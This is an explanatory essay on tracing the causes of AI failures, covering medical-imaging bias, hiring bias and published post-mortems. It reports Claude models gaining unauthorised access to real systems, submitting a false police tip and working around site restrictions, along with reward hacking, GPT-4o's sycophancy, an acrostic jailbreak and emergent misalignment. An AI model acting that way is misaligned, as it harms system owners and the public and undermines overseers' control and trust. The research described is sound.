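Networks often learn shortcuts, features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. Networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, according to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do*. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts, including the make of the scanner and the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment.

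Once somebody suspects such a shortcut, it is about as easy to investigate as a bias. A researcher can photograph the same mole with and without ink, or count errors separately for patients with and without a drain. Shortcuts are harder to investigate when they rely on something people cannot see.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, and almost as well on those from other hospitals.

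The researchers then tested possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with a score of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment could also predict race. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole image.

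The team also filtered out the coarse structure of the images until its radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays, and the networks still performed well. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features responsible, and concluded that it might be impossible to make such networks "colorblind" by deleting the racial information.

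Other researchers think the cues are less mysterious. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on heart ultrasound videos. They predicted age and sex well, but race less accurately, and this ability did not carry over well to another institution. The networks seemed to infer race from characteristics known to differ between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes the prediction of race largely to how hospitals take the images. That is hard to reconcile with the networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained on a single type of equipment, so the mechanism remains in dispute.

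### Repairs without an explanation

A network that can predict race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis, and Gichoya and colleagues did not measure any new gaps in diagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already found that networks more often declared sick patients healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

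Some proposed repairs do not require anyone to know what the cues are. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe the racial information as spread throughout the X-ray. Yet they report that cropping the image to a box around the lungs can reduce the networks' reliance on that information without making the diagnoses worse. This fits an earlier finding that the area outside the lungs revealed more about race than the lungs did.

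Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, suggest looking first for an even simpler cause. A network gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital treats every score above a threshold as positive. Suppose the scores run five points higher in one group, for sick and healthy patients alike. The network separates sick from healthy equally well in both groups, but at a shared threshold of 50, the group with higher scores gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses. Raising the threshold to 55 for that group would remove the difference without retraining.

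In tests of 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race, no model's ability to separate sick from healthy patients differed significantly between racial groups within a hospital. The false alarm rate did differ significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6. The pattern was the same in networks trained on racially balanced data and even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about X-rays. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a hidden peculiarity of a particular network.

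Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether new thresholds fix the bias. Even if new thresholds equalize error rates, the same result will generally indicate a different risk in each group when the disease is more common in one of them, as happened when a town with more cases adopted the clinic's test. Somebody therefore has to decide which inequality counts as the bias before anyone can say that it has been fixed.

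### When chance decides what a network learns

The health program's bias came from a choice that its makers could reverse. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes failures that do not come from a deliberate choice. Training is underspecified when it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the usual tests, which use new examples of the same kind as the training data.

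The toy network for oranges, with one weight for the peel and one for the red net, shows how this happens. If every orange in the photographs lies in a net, training moves both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. Weights that start at 0.2 and 0.1 end at 0.55 and 0.45, while weights that start at 0.1 and 0.8 end at 0.15 and 0.85. Both versions give every orange in a net a perfect score of 1, so no test on such photographs can tell them apart. A loose orange scores 0.55 in the first version and 0.15 in the second, only because the random starting weights were different.

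D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All were about 76% accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten networks for detecting eye disease performed alike on images from familiar cameras, but their results diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

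Bias can vary by chance too. In one study, researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although they all did their main task about equally well.

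An investigator who asked why one version was so much more stereotyped than another would learn only that it had started from a different random number, which gives no guidance on what to change. But because accuracy and stereotyping were almost unrelated, a developer could train several versions, measure the stereotyping in each and keep the one with the least. This works only for properties that somebody has thought of measuring. Nobody would have compared how the eye-disease networks handled a new camera, for example, without first suspecting that cameras mattered.

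### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A correction that works in one setting may also fail in another. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed demographic shortcuts from networks for X-rays and other medical images. The gaps between groups narrowed and the networks remained accurate as long as new patients resembled those in the training data, but the fairness did not carry over to other settings. They warn regulators that a developer's assurance that a model was fair when tested does not guarantee that it will be fair elsewhere.

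In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, co-lead author Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. Many hospitals don't have enough. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a hospital that adopts a system from elsewhere most likely has no expert labels for its own images, because labels are expensive. Without them, it cannot calculate error rates for any group. Bias is easier to fix than other failures when these labels are available, so this advantage is weakest where hospitals import systems trained on patients in richer countries.

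### Hiring decisions by language models

Language models make it easy to repeat the experiment that Mullainathan and Bertrand ran by fax. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models the same résumés under different names and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The instructions warned against discrimination. In the simple version of the task, these warnings removed almost all of the bias.

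Then the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White candidates and female candidates over male candidates. The gaps came and went unpredictably. With a description of Meta, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed this bias, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

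The written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer reading the explanations one by one would have found nothing wrong, but the bias was obvious from a simple count of interviews.

Karvonen and Marks also looked for the origin of the bias. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the bias stayed about the same when they deleted them, and they found no other explanation. They repaired the models anyway by editing their internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text.

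To do this, they averaged the internal states for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, suitably rescaled, gives a direction u. Every internal state v has a position along this direction, written ⟨v, u⟩, and the edit moves it to the midpoint b between the groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

If the two groups average 1 and 3 along the direction, the midpoint is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves to 2, and everything in the internal state independent of this direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the network.

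The edit worked on all four open models in the experiment, whose internal states outsiders can access. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. It even worked when the résumés contained no names but mentioned membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had calculated the direction from other texts. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, and the worst affected lost 3.7 points. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, generally without detailed job descriptions, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

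A measured gap between groups may also be part of a more general instability in the model. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models for ranking applicants can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to a change of race or gender. An auditor who compared only Black and White names would call the gap racial bias, and might remove it while leaving the models just as erratic in other ways. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes varying many features of candidates and jobs to work out how much weight a model gives each and whether the weights differ between groups, but it has no results yet.

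### A difference of degree

Of the five questions about a failure, bias has the greatest advantage on pattern, because people know beforehand which groups to compare. But any other failure has the same advantage once somebody guesses what the failing cases have in common. Before anyone suspected the ink on the skin, the errors it caused would have looked unrelated. Once someone did, a student could count them as a pattern. The staff might even find a pattern behind the bread that was mistaken for a coconut, if they photographed the loaf from different angles and under different lights until they found what set off the error. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it depends mostly on how well people can guess what to vary.

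Bias is not generally easier to detect than other failures. Detecting any failure requires someone to know the right answers, and detecting bias also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The mechanism behind bias is no easier to find either, as the long search for racial cues in X-rays shows. The origin of the bias was easy to find in the health program because the makers had chosen the target themselves, but in the hiring models, a reasonable guess about the origin turned out to be wrong.

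In practice, bias differs most from a single odd error in how it can be repaired. Karvonen and Marks could not say why the models favoured some candidates, but they could count interviews before and after the edit and see that the gap had nearly closed. They had not diagnosed the cause, so they could not predict which employer's instructions would produce the next gap. This approach may still be enough for an employer who has thousands of applicants and regularly counts the results. It does not help an applicant whom the model rejected for some unrelated and peculiar reason, because her case would hardly change the totals.

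## When an AI system fails, can its makers trace the cause?

The hiring experiments did not reveal where the bias came from. A company that trains its own models has more evidence to examine, including the training data, earlier versions of the model and records of how its answers were scored during training. Several companies have published post-mortems, or investigations of what caused a failure. These are the most direct test of Pearl's claim that nobody has a clue what went wrong.

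### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find the increases especially alarming.

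A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", which had standing instructions to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from a trend on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

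The staff suspected that training had caused the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and the model's weights are adjusted so that it gives high-scoring kinds of answer more often. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

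This did not explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the word counts through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. The company's explanation is that a habit learned through reinforcement learning does not stay confined to the situation in which it was rewarded, and that later training reinforced this one by using some of the model's own answers as examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

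OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, OpenAI could only add a written instruction to suppress these mentions.

Pearl's claim does not hold for the goblins. OpenAI found the pattern, a convincing origin and a plausible repair without having to explain what happened inside the network. Pearl said a fault may lie in the program, the method or the environment, and this one lay in the method. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, since much of it is two curves that rose together. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would have tested the explanation directly, but OpenAI reports no such run. The case was also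 unusually easy, because the symptom was a rare word that a computer can count, and the same word appeared in the training data.

### An update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly attributed this to the company's focusing too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had found this explanation thin, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he welcomed the longer account that followed, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

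In the longer account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

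The company said cautiously that each change "may have played a part". Suppose users start to notice flattery at a level of 10, and each of three changes adds 4. Together they reach 12, and removing any one brings the level down to 8. Each change is then a cause, in the sense that the problem would not have occurred without it, but none would have caused the problem by itself. To measure each change's contribution properly, a developer would have to compare every combination of changes, as with the clinic's percentages, but here each combination needs its own training run.

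OpenAI could end the problem without knowing how much each part of the update had contributed to it. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A rollback works whenever the previous version was good, whatever is wrong with the new one. But the developers also wanted to keep most of the update, and for that they had to know which parts were bad.

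Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The fault was again in the method, although the feedback that shaped the method came from outside the company.

### Three bugs around a healthy network

Sometimes the fault lies outside the network. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the model (Pearl's "program").

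One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault, a wrong setting, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked questions in English found Thai characters in the replies.

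The history of the remaining fault began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable next token was sometimes missing from the list of candidates. One part of the calculation stored its numbers with 16 bits and another with 32, so the two could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault. A fast routine for picking out the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on such things as which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

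Engineers eventually reproduced this error with a short piece of code that gave the right result on ordinary processors and the wrong one on the specialised chips. They replaced the fast routine with an exact one. This is the kind of repair that Pearl finds lacking in deep learning. Even so, the first fix came about a month after the first bug. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The network's opacity probably made the problem harder to find, since a bad answer from a working model looks much like one from a faulty server.

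The engineers never established whether the faulty routine had affected Sonnet 4. They thought it might have, but could not reproduce the error there after a long investigation, and rolled back the change for that model to be safe.

### A diagnosis withdrawn

A much harder case came in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a partner's configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first concluded that this was mainly an operational failure, and that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning and wasn't supported by further tests.

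The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but the earlier events seemed to bias how it read it.

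The investigators also restarted the run from saved points with one thing changed. When they added a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came directly before its next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. This supports the idea that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing, and Anthropic found the same pattern in two other incidents.

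To find the origin of this tendency, Anthropic compared model versions by scoring the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10 in twelve simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, many older models somewhat more, and the two newest less than 2. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward them directly.

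Anthropic then took a copy of Mythos 5 saved halfway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with one change. It added practice tasks, including some that reward a model for accepting that a task cannot be done. The model's average score was about 5.2 before this training and about 2.8 after it, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks in time for Mythos 5 but chose a version of the model trained without them, partly because its employees found that version more usable. It now calls that choice a mistake.

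This experiment shows that the tasks help, but not where the biased reasoning came from, just as aspirin can cure a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. Anthropic concluded that it had found no definitive root cause.

One possible cause is reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed this. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. Flawed training can evidently cause this kind of behaviour. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight ordinary models, so the experiment does not show whether reward hacking explains what it did in July.

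The case involves all of Pearl's places. The test software had the wrong settings, a fault in the program, and training had left the model with a tendency to reason badly, a fault in the method. The surroundings had also changed. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was usually right, until someone connected it to the real internet. Anthropic could prevent a repetition by closing the connection and monitoring the tests, without settling the question of the model's reasoning. It still wants an answer because it does not want to depend on every connection being closed.

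### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes further, milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in one of its tools.

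The best-known case was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to the Philadelphia police. As The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, Claude wrote on 18 July that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

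Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police on 7 October. The police, who had also missed the tip because it went to spam, called the delay unacceptable. Finding the cause seems to have been easier than discovering the tip. Anyone who reads the instructions can see the gap in them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company thinks, based on the transcript, that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, although it says this view may change.

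Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The term describes a pattern well, but it doesn't explain why the models persist. It also fits the police tip poorly, since no instruction prohibited using the form.

The earlier security incidents show how much detection depends on the search. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, including one with a fourth incident. The company then ran a simple filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it selected. This search found no other incident as serious, but no person could have read even the selected transcripts.

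### Which training examples were responsible?

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because it knew which word to look for, but nobody can search for biased reasoning that way. Influence functions, a method from statistics, are meant to help in such cases by estimating how an output would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data.

Suppose a simplified supermarket till has only one weight, for the red net. It learns from ten photographs of fruit in nets, eight of oranges, for which the right score is 1, and two of grapefruit, for which it is 0. The best fit is a weight of 0.8. Deleting one grapefruit photograph and retraining would raise the weight to 8/9, or about 0.889. The influence method estimates this change without retraining, by dividing the till's error on that photograph, 0.8, by the number of photographs. It predicts a rise of 0.08, to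 0.88. Deleting an orange photograph would lower the weight by only about 0.02, so each grapefruit photograph has about four times the influence of each orange photograph.

For a network with many weights, the estimated change in a score s after deleting example z is

Δs ≈ (1/n) · ∇sᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L(z) is the error on the deleted example. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per weight, and H is a table of how these slopes change as the weights change. In the one-weight example, L is half the squared error and its slope is 0.8. H and the slope of the score are both 1, which gives the 0.08.

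The computation is large mainly because of H, a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. They also need the list of slopes for every training example they want to consider, and newer methods compress each list to a few thousand numbers so that a computer can store and compare them. Each of these shortcuts saves work but makes the result less accurate.

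The estimate is also least reliable for large changes and large networks, where a developer would most like to use it. It assumes a small change to a network that has already reached its best fit. If the staff deleted five of the eight oranges, the method would predict a weight of 0.7, but retraining would give 0.6. Large networks often stop training well before they reach a best fit, and they respond to changes in less regular ways. A developer can check the estimate by retraining without the suspected examples, but each check takes another training run, and the result varies with the random seed, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their image classifiers.

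The method is also harder to apply to a habit like the goblins. If thousands of examples contain the word, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. The method would have to test groups of examples, and somebody would have to guess which ones to group. OpenAI's word search was cruder, but it found the whole group at once.

### Which agent made the mistake?

Many companies now have several language models work together as agents. For example, one may search the web, another write code and another check the result. When such a system fails, engineers can read what every agent wrote at every step. This is in some ways easier than reading a model's weights, but the cause can still be hard to find because the record may be long and several agents may have made mistakes.

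Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 such teams and tested whether language models could find the responsible agent and the decisive step. They call an error decisive if correcting that action, and adjusting everything afterwards to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

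Suppose a team of agents has to find the price of a concert ticket for Friday. At step 3 the browsing agent reads the price for Thursday, at step 5 another agent correctly adds the booking fee, and at step 7 the checking agent approves the total. Either a correct reading at step 3 or a proper check at step 7 would have saved the run. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the browsing agent is responsible. An engineer trying to prevent similar failures might still prefer to improve the checker, because it could also catch other mistakes.

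Three experts had to imagine the answer to this counterfactual question for 184 failures. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for language models to find the mistake in the record of a failed task: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain it. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. When the team of agents had been built by hand, the highest accuracy for the step was 8.8%.

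Those models dated from early 2025. In October 2026, *DeFA* reported that step-by-step reading found the exact step in up to 27.2% of the same failures and came within three steps in 60.9%. It identified the right agent in up to 46.7%. *DeFA* used this method only as a baseline for a more elaborate one, so the figures are not an upper limit on what current models can do.

Results for single agents are much better on a newer test. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a known error and kept only the runs that then failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this produced 12,326 failures with known causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution there is "nearly saturated", meaning that systems already identify the cause in almost all of them. Failures in teams of agents remain harder to trace. Every failure in this test also has one planted error, so it is unclear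 how well the results carry over to natural failures, which may have several causes or none that stands out.

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to look for the exact step that caused a real failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a test with expert labels from several perspectives, because the record may support more than one answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) raises a different problem. The labelled step tends to be in predictable places, so a program can score points by guessing the usual position without understanding what went wrong. The paper therefore counts only what a method achieves beyond such guessing.

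### What a post-mortem leaves out

Most of these investigations explain why something became more common, but they seldom explain a single output. After a rise of 175%, there are 275 mentions of goblins for every 100 before. If nothing else changed, about 175 of them are due to the training and 100 would have appeared anyway, but nobody can tell which. A language model also chooses each token partly at random, so the same question may produce a goblin one time and not the next. Being unable to explain a single output hardly matters when it is about goblins, but it would matter to a job applicant rejected by an AI system.

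The published cases are also a poor guide to how often companies find the cause, because nobody outside them knows how many investigations ended without a result. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its systems, and a company has little reason to publicize a failure it cannot explain. The goblins were harmless and funny, and OpenAI had explained most of the behaviour by the time it published its account. One exception is Anthropic's admission that it found no definitive cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but the company had already made that incident public.

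Outsiders can help trace a failure. Users noticed the goblins and the flattery, and complaints helped Anthropic isolate its bugs. But a user who counted goblins could not have found the reward signal that favoured them, or the examples that carried the habit into GPT-5.5. OpenAI has those, along with the older versions of the model needed for comparison.

The companies therefore largely investigate themselves, and Anthropic's withdrawn explanation shows that an early account can mislead even if the company later corrects it. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the security incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, whereas a public body investigating a plane crash doesn't need the airline's consent.

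## Can looking inside a model, or asking it, show why it erred?

Because a network is a calculation on a computer, engineers studying its failure can save every internal value, change one of them and run the same input again. Accident investigators cannot fly a crashed plane again with one bolt tightened, and neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain. In examples from *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, researchers removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off particular neurons, the units of the network. They also made a trained agent unable to see one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

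This is Pearl's kind of experiment, like overriding the wiring of his two lamps. Engineers can override any part of a network, and can compute the effect of do(neuron 512 = 0) exactly. But Pearl's diagrams start from variables people already understand, such as a disease and a test result, while training produces only numbers, so neuron 512 comes with no label for what it represents. In a 2023 post quoted in Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic said this gap in understanding makes failures hard to diagnose and fix.

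### Finding variables with names

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple diagram correctly describes a complicated network. An engineer proposes a diagram with a few named variables, and a translation that matches each setting of a variable with a pattern of activity in the network. Then she changes a variable in the diagram and makes the matching change in the network. If the diagram and the network give the same answer for every such change, the diagram is a faithful summary of how the network works, even though it leaves out almost all the detail.

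Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. A plausible diagram is city → state → capital, in which do(state = California) gives Sacramento. The researchers suppressed the activity that seemed to represent Texas and added the activity that the model shows for California when asked about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as a middle step, but the diagram is incomplete, because the researchers found signs that the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

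To run such a test, researchers first have to find the activity that stands for Texas. They originally hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. When that seemed to fail, they adopted the theory, called superposition, that networks store concepts in combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. This saves space, because 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons and look as if there were bread in the picture too. A network can tolerate this if most concepts rarely occur together.

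The usual tool for unpacking the combinations is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state h as a sum of directions from a very long list:

h ≈ Σ aᵢ · dᵢ

Training pushes nearly all of the amounts aᵢ to zero. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4. We could describe this as 3 units of the first neuron's direction, (1, 0), plus 4 units of the second's, (0, 1), or as 5 units of the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Training favors the second description because it uses one direction instead of two. Researchers call such directions features, and name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

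But a shorter description is not necessarily the one the network uses. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection to religion. Wentworth's complaint about the labels on causal diagrams also applies here. A feature's name is a guess, which researchers can test by changing the feature and seeing what the model does.

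### Why a model invents facts about half-familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They first trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. They added correction terms, which nobody can interpret, where the replacement's numbers differed from the original's. They then deleted the weaker arrows and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original model.

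One graph concerned invented facts. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can find no record of him. The graph shows a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever someone asks the model a question. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers basketball. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

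The model goes wrong when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. It credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. Suppose the tendency to decline starts at 5, a name subtracts up to 8 points depending on how familiar it is, and the model declines if the total stays above zero. Jordan's name subtracts 8, leaving −3, so the model answers, while Batkin's subtracts nothing, so it declines. A fairly familiar name might subtract 6, leaving −1, and the model would answer whether or not it knew any of the person's papers. The model is using familiarity as a shortcut, and it usually, but not always, knows the answer when the name is familiar.

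This comes close to a full diagnosis because it explains the mechanism and predicts where the error will recur, which is with people whose names the model recognises but about whom it has little information. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features for Karpathy strongly enough, the model declined to answer. But this would be a poor repair, because doing the same in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty about basketball. The account also has gaps. The changes had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although the graph suggested it would.

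Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In one unsatisfying case, the researchers described a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model sensibly proposed asking about chest pain. The graph did not make clear whether the model had weighed one heart condition against another or had merely associated chest pain with heart trouble.

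The method has particular difficulty explaining why something did not happen. Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but it began to comply when the word was hidden in the first letters of four other words. The graph showed that the model had assembled the word letter by letter, with no internal sign of recognising it beforehand. The model still did not refuse after writing the word, and a graph of active features cannot show why other features stayed inactive. The researchers guessed that the model had registered the topic of bombs without connecting it to the request to make one. They could make the model refuse at once by artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point. They reached their explanation by comparing several graphs, forming a theory and testing it, which takes time for each failure.

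### A persona behind bad behaviour

Diagnosis is easier when investigators can compare a faulty model with an earlier, healthy one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

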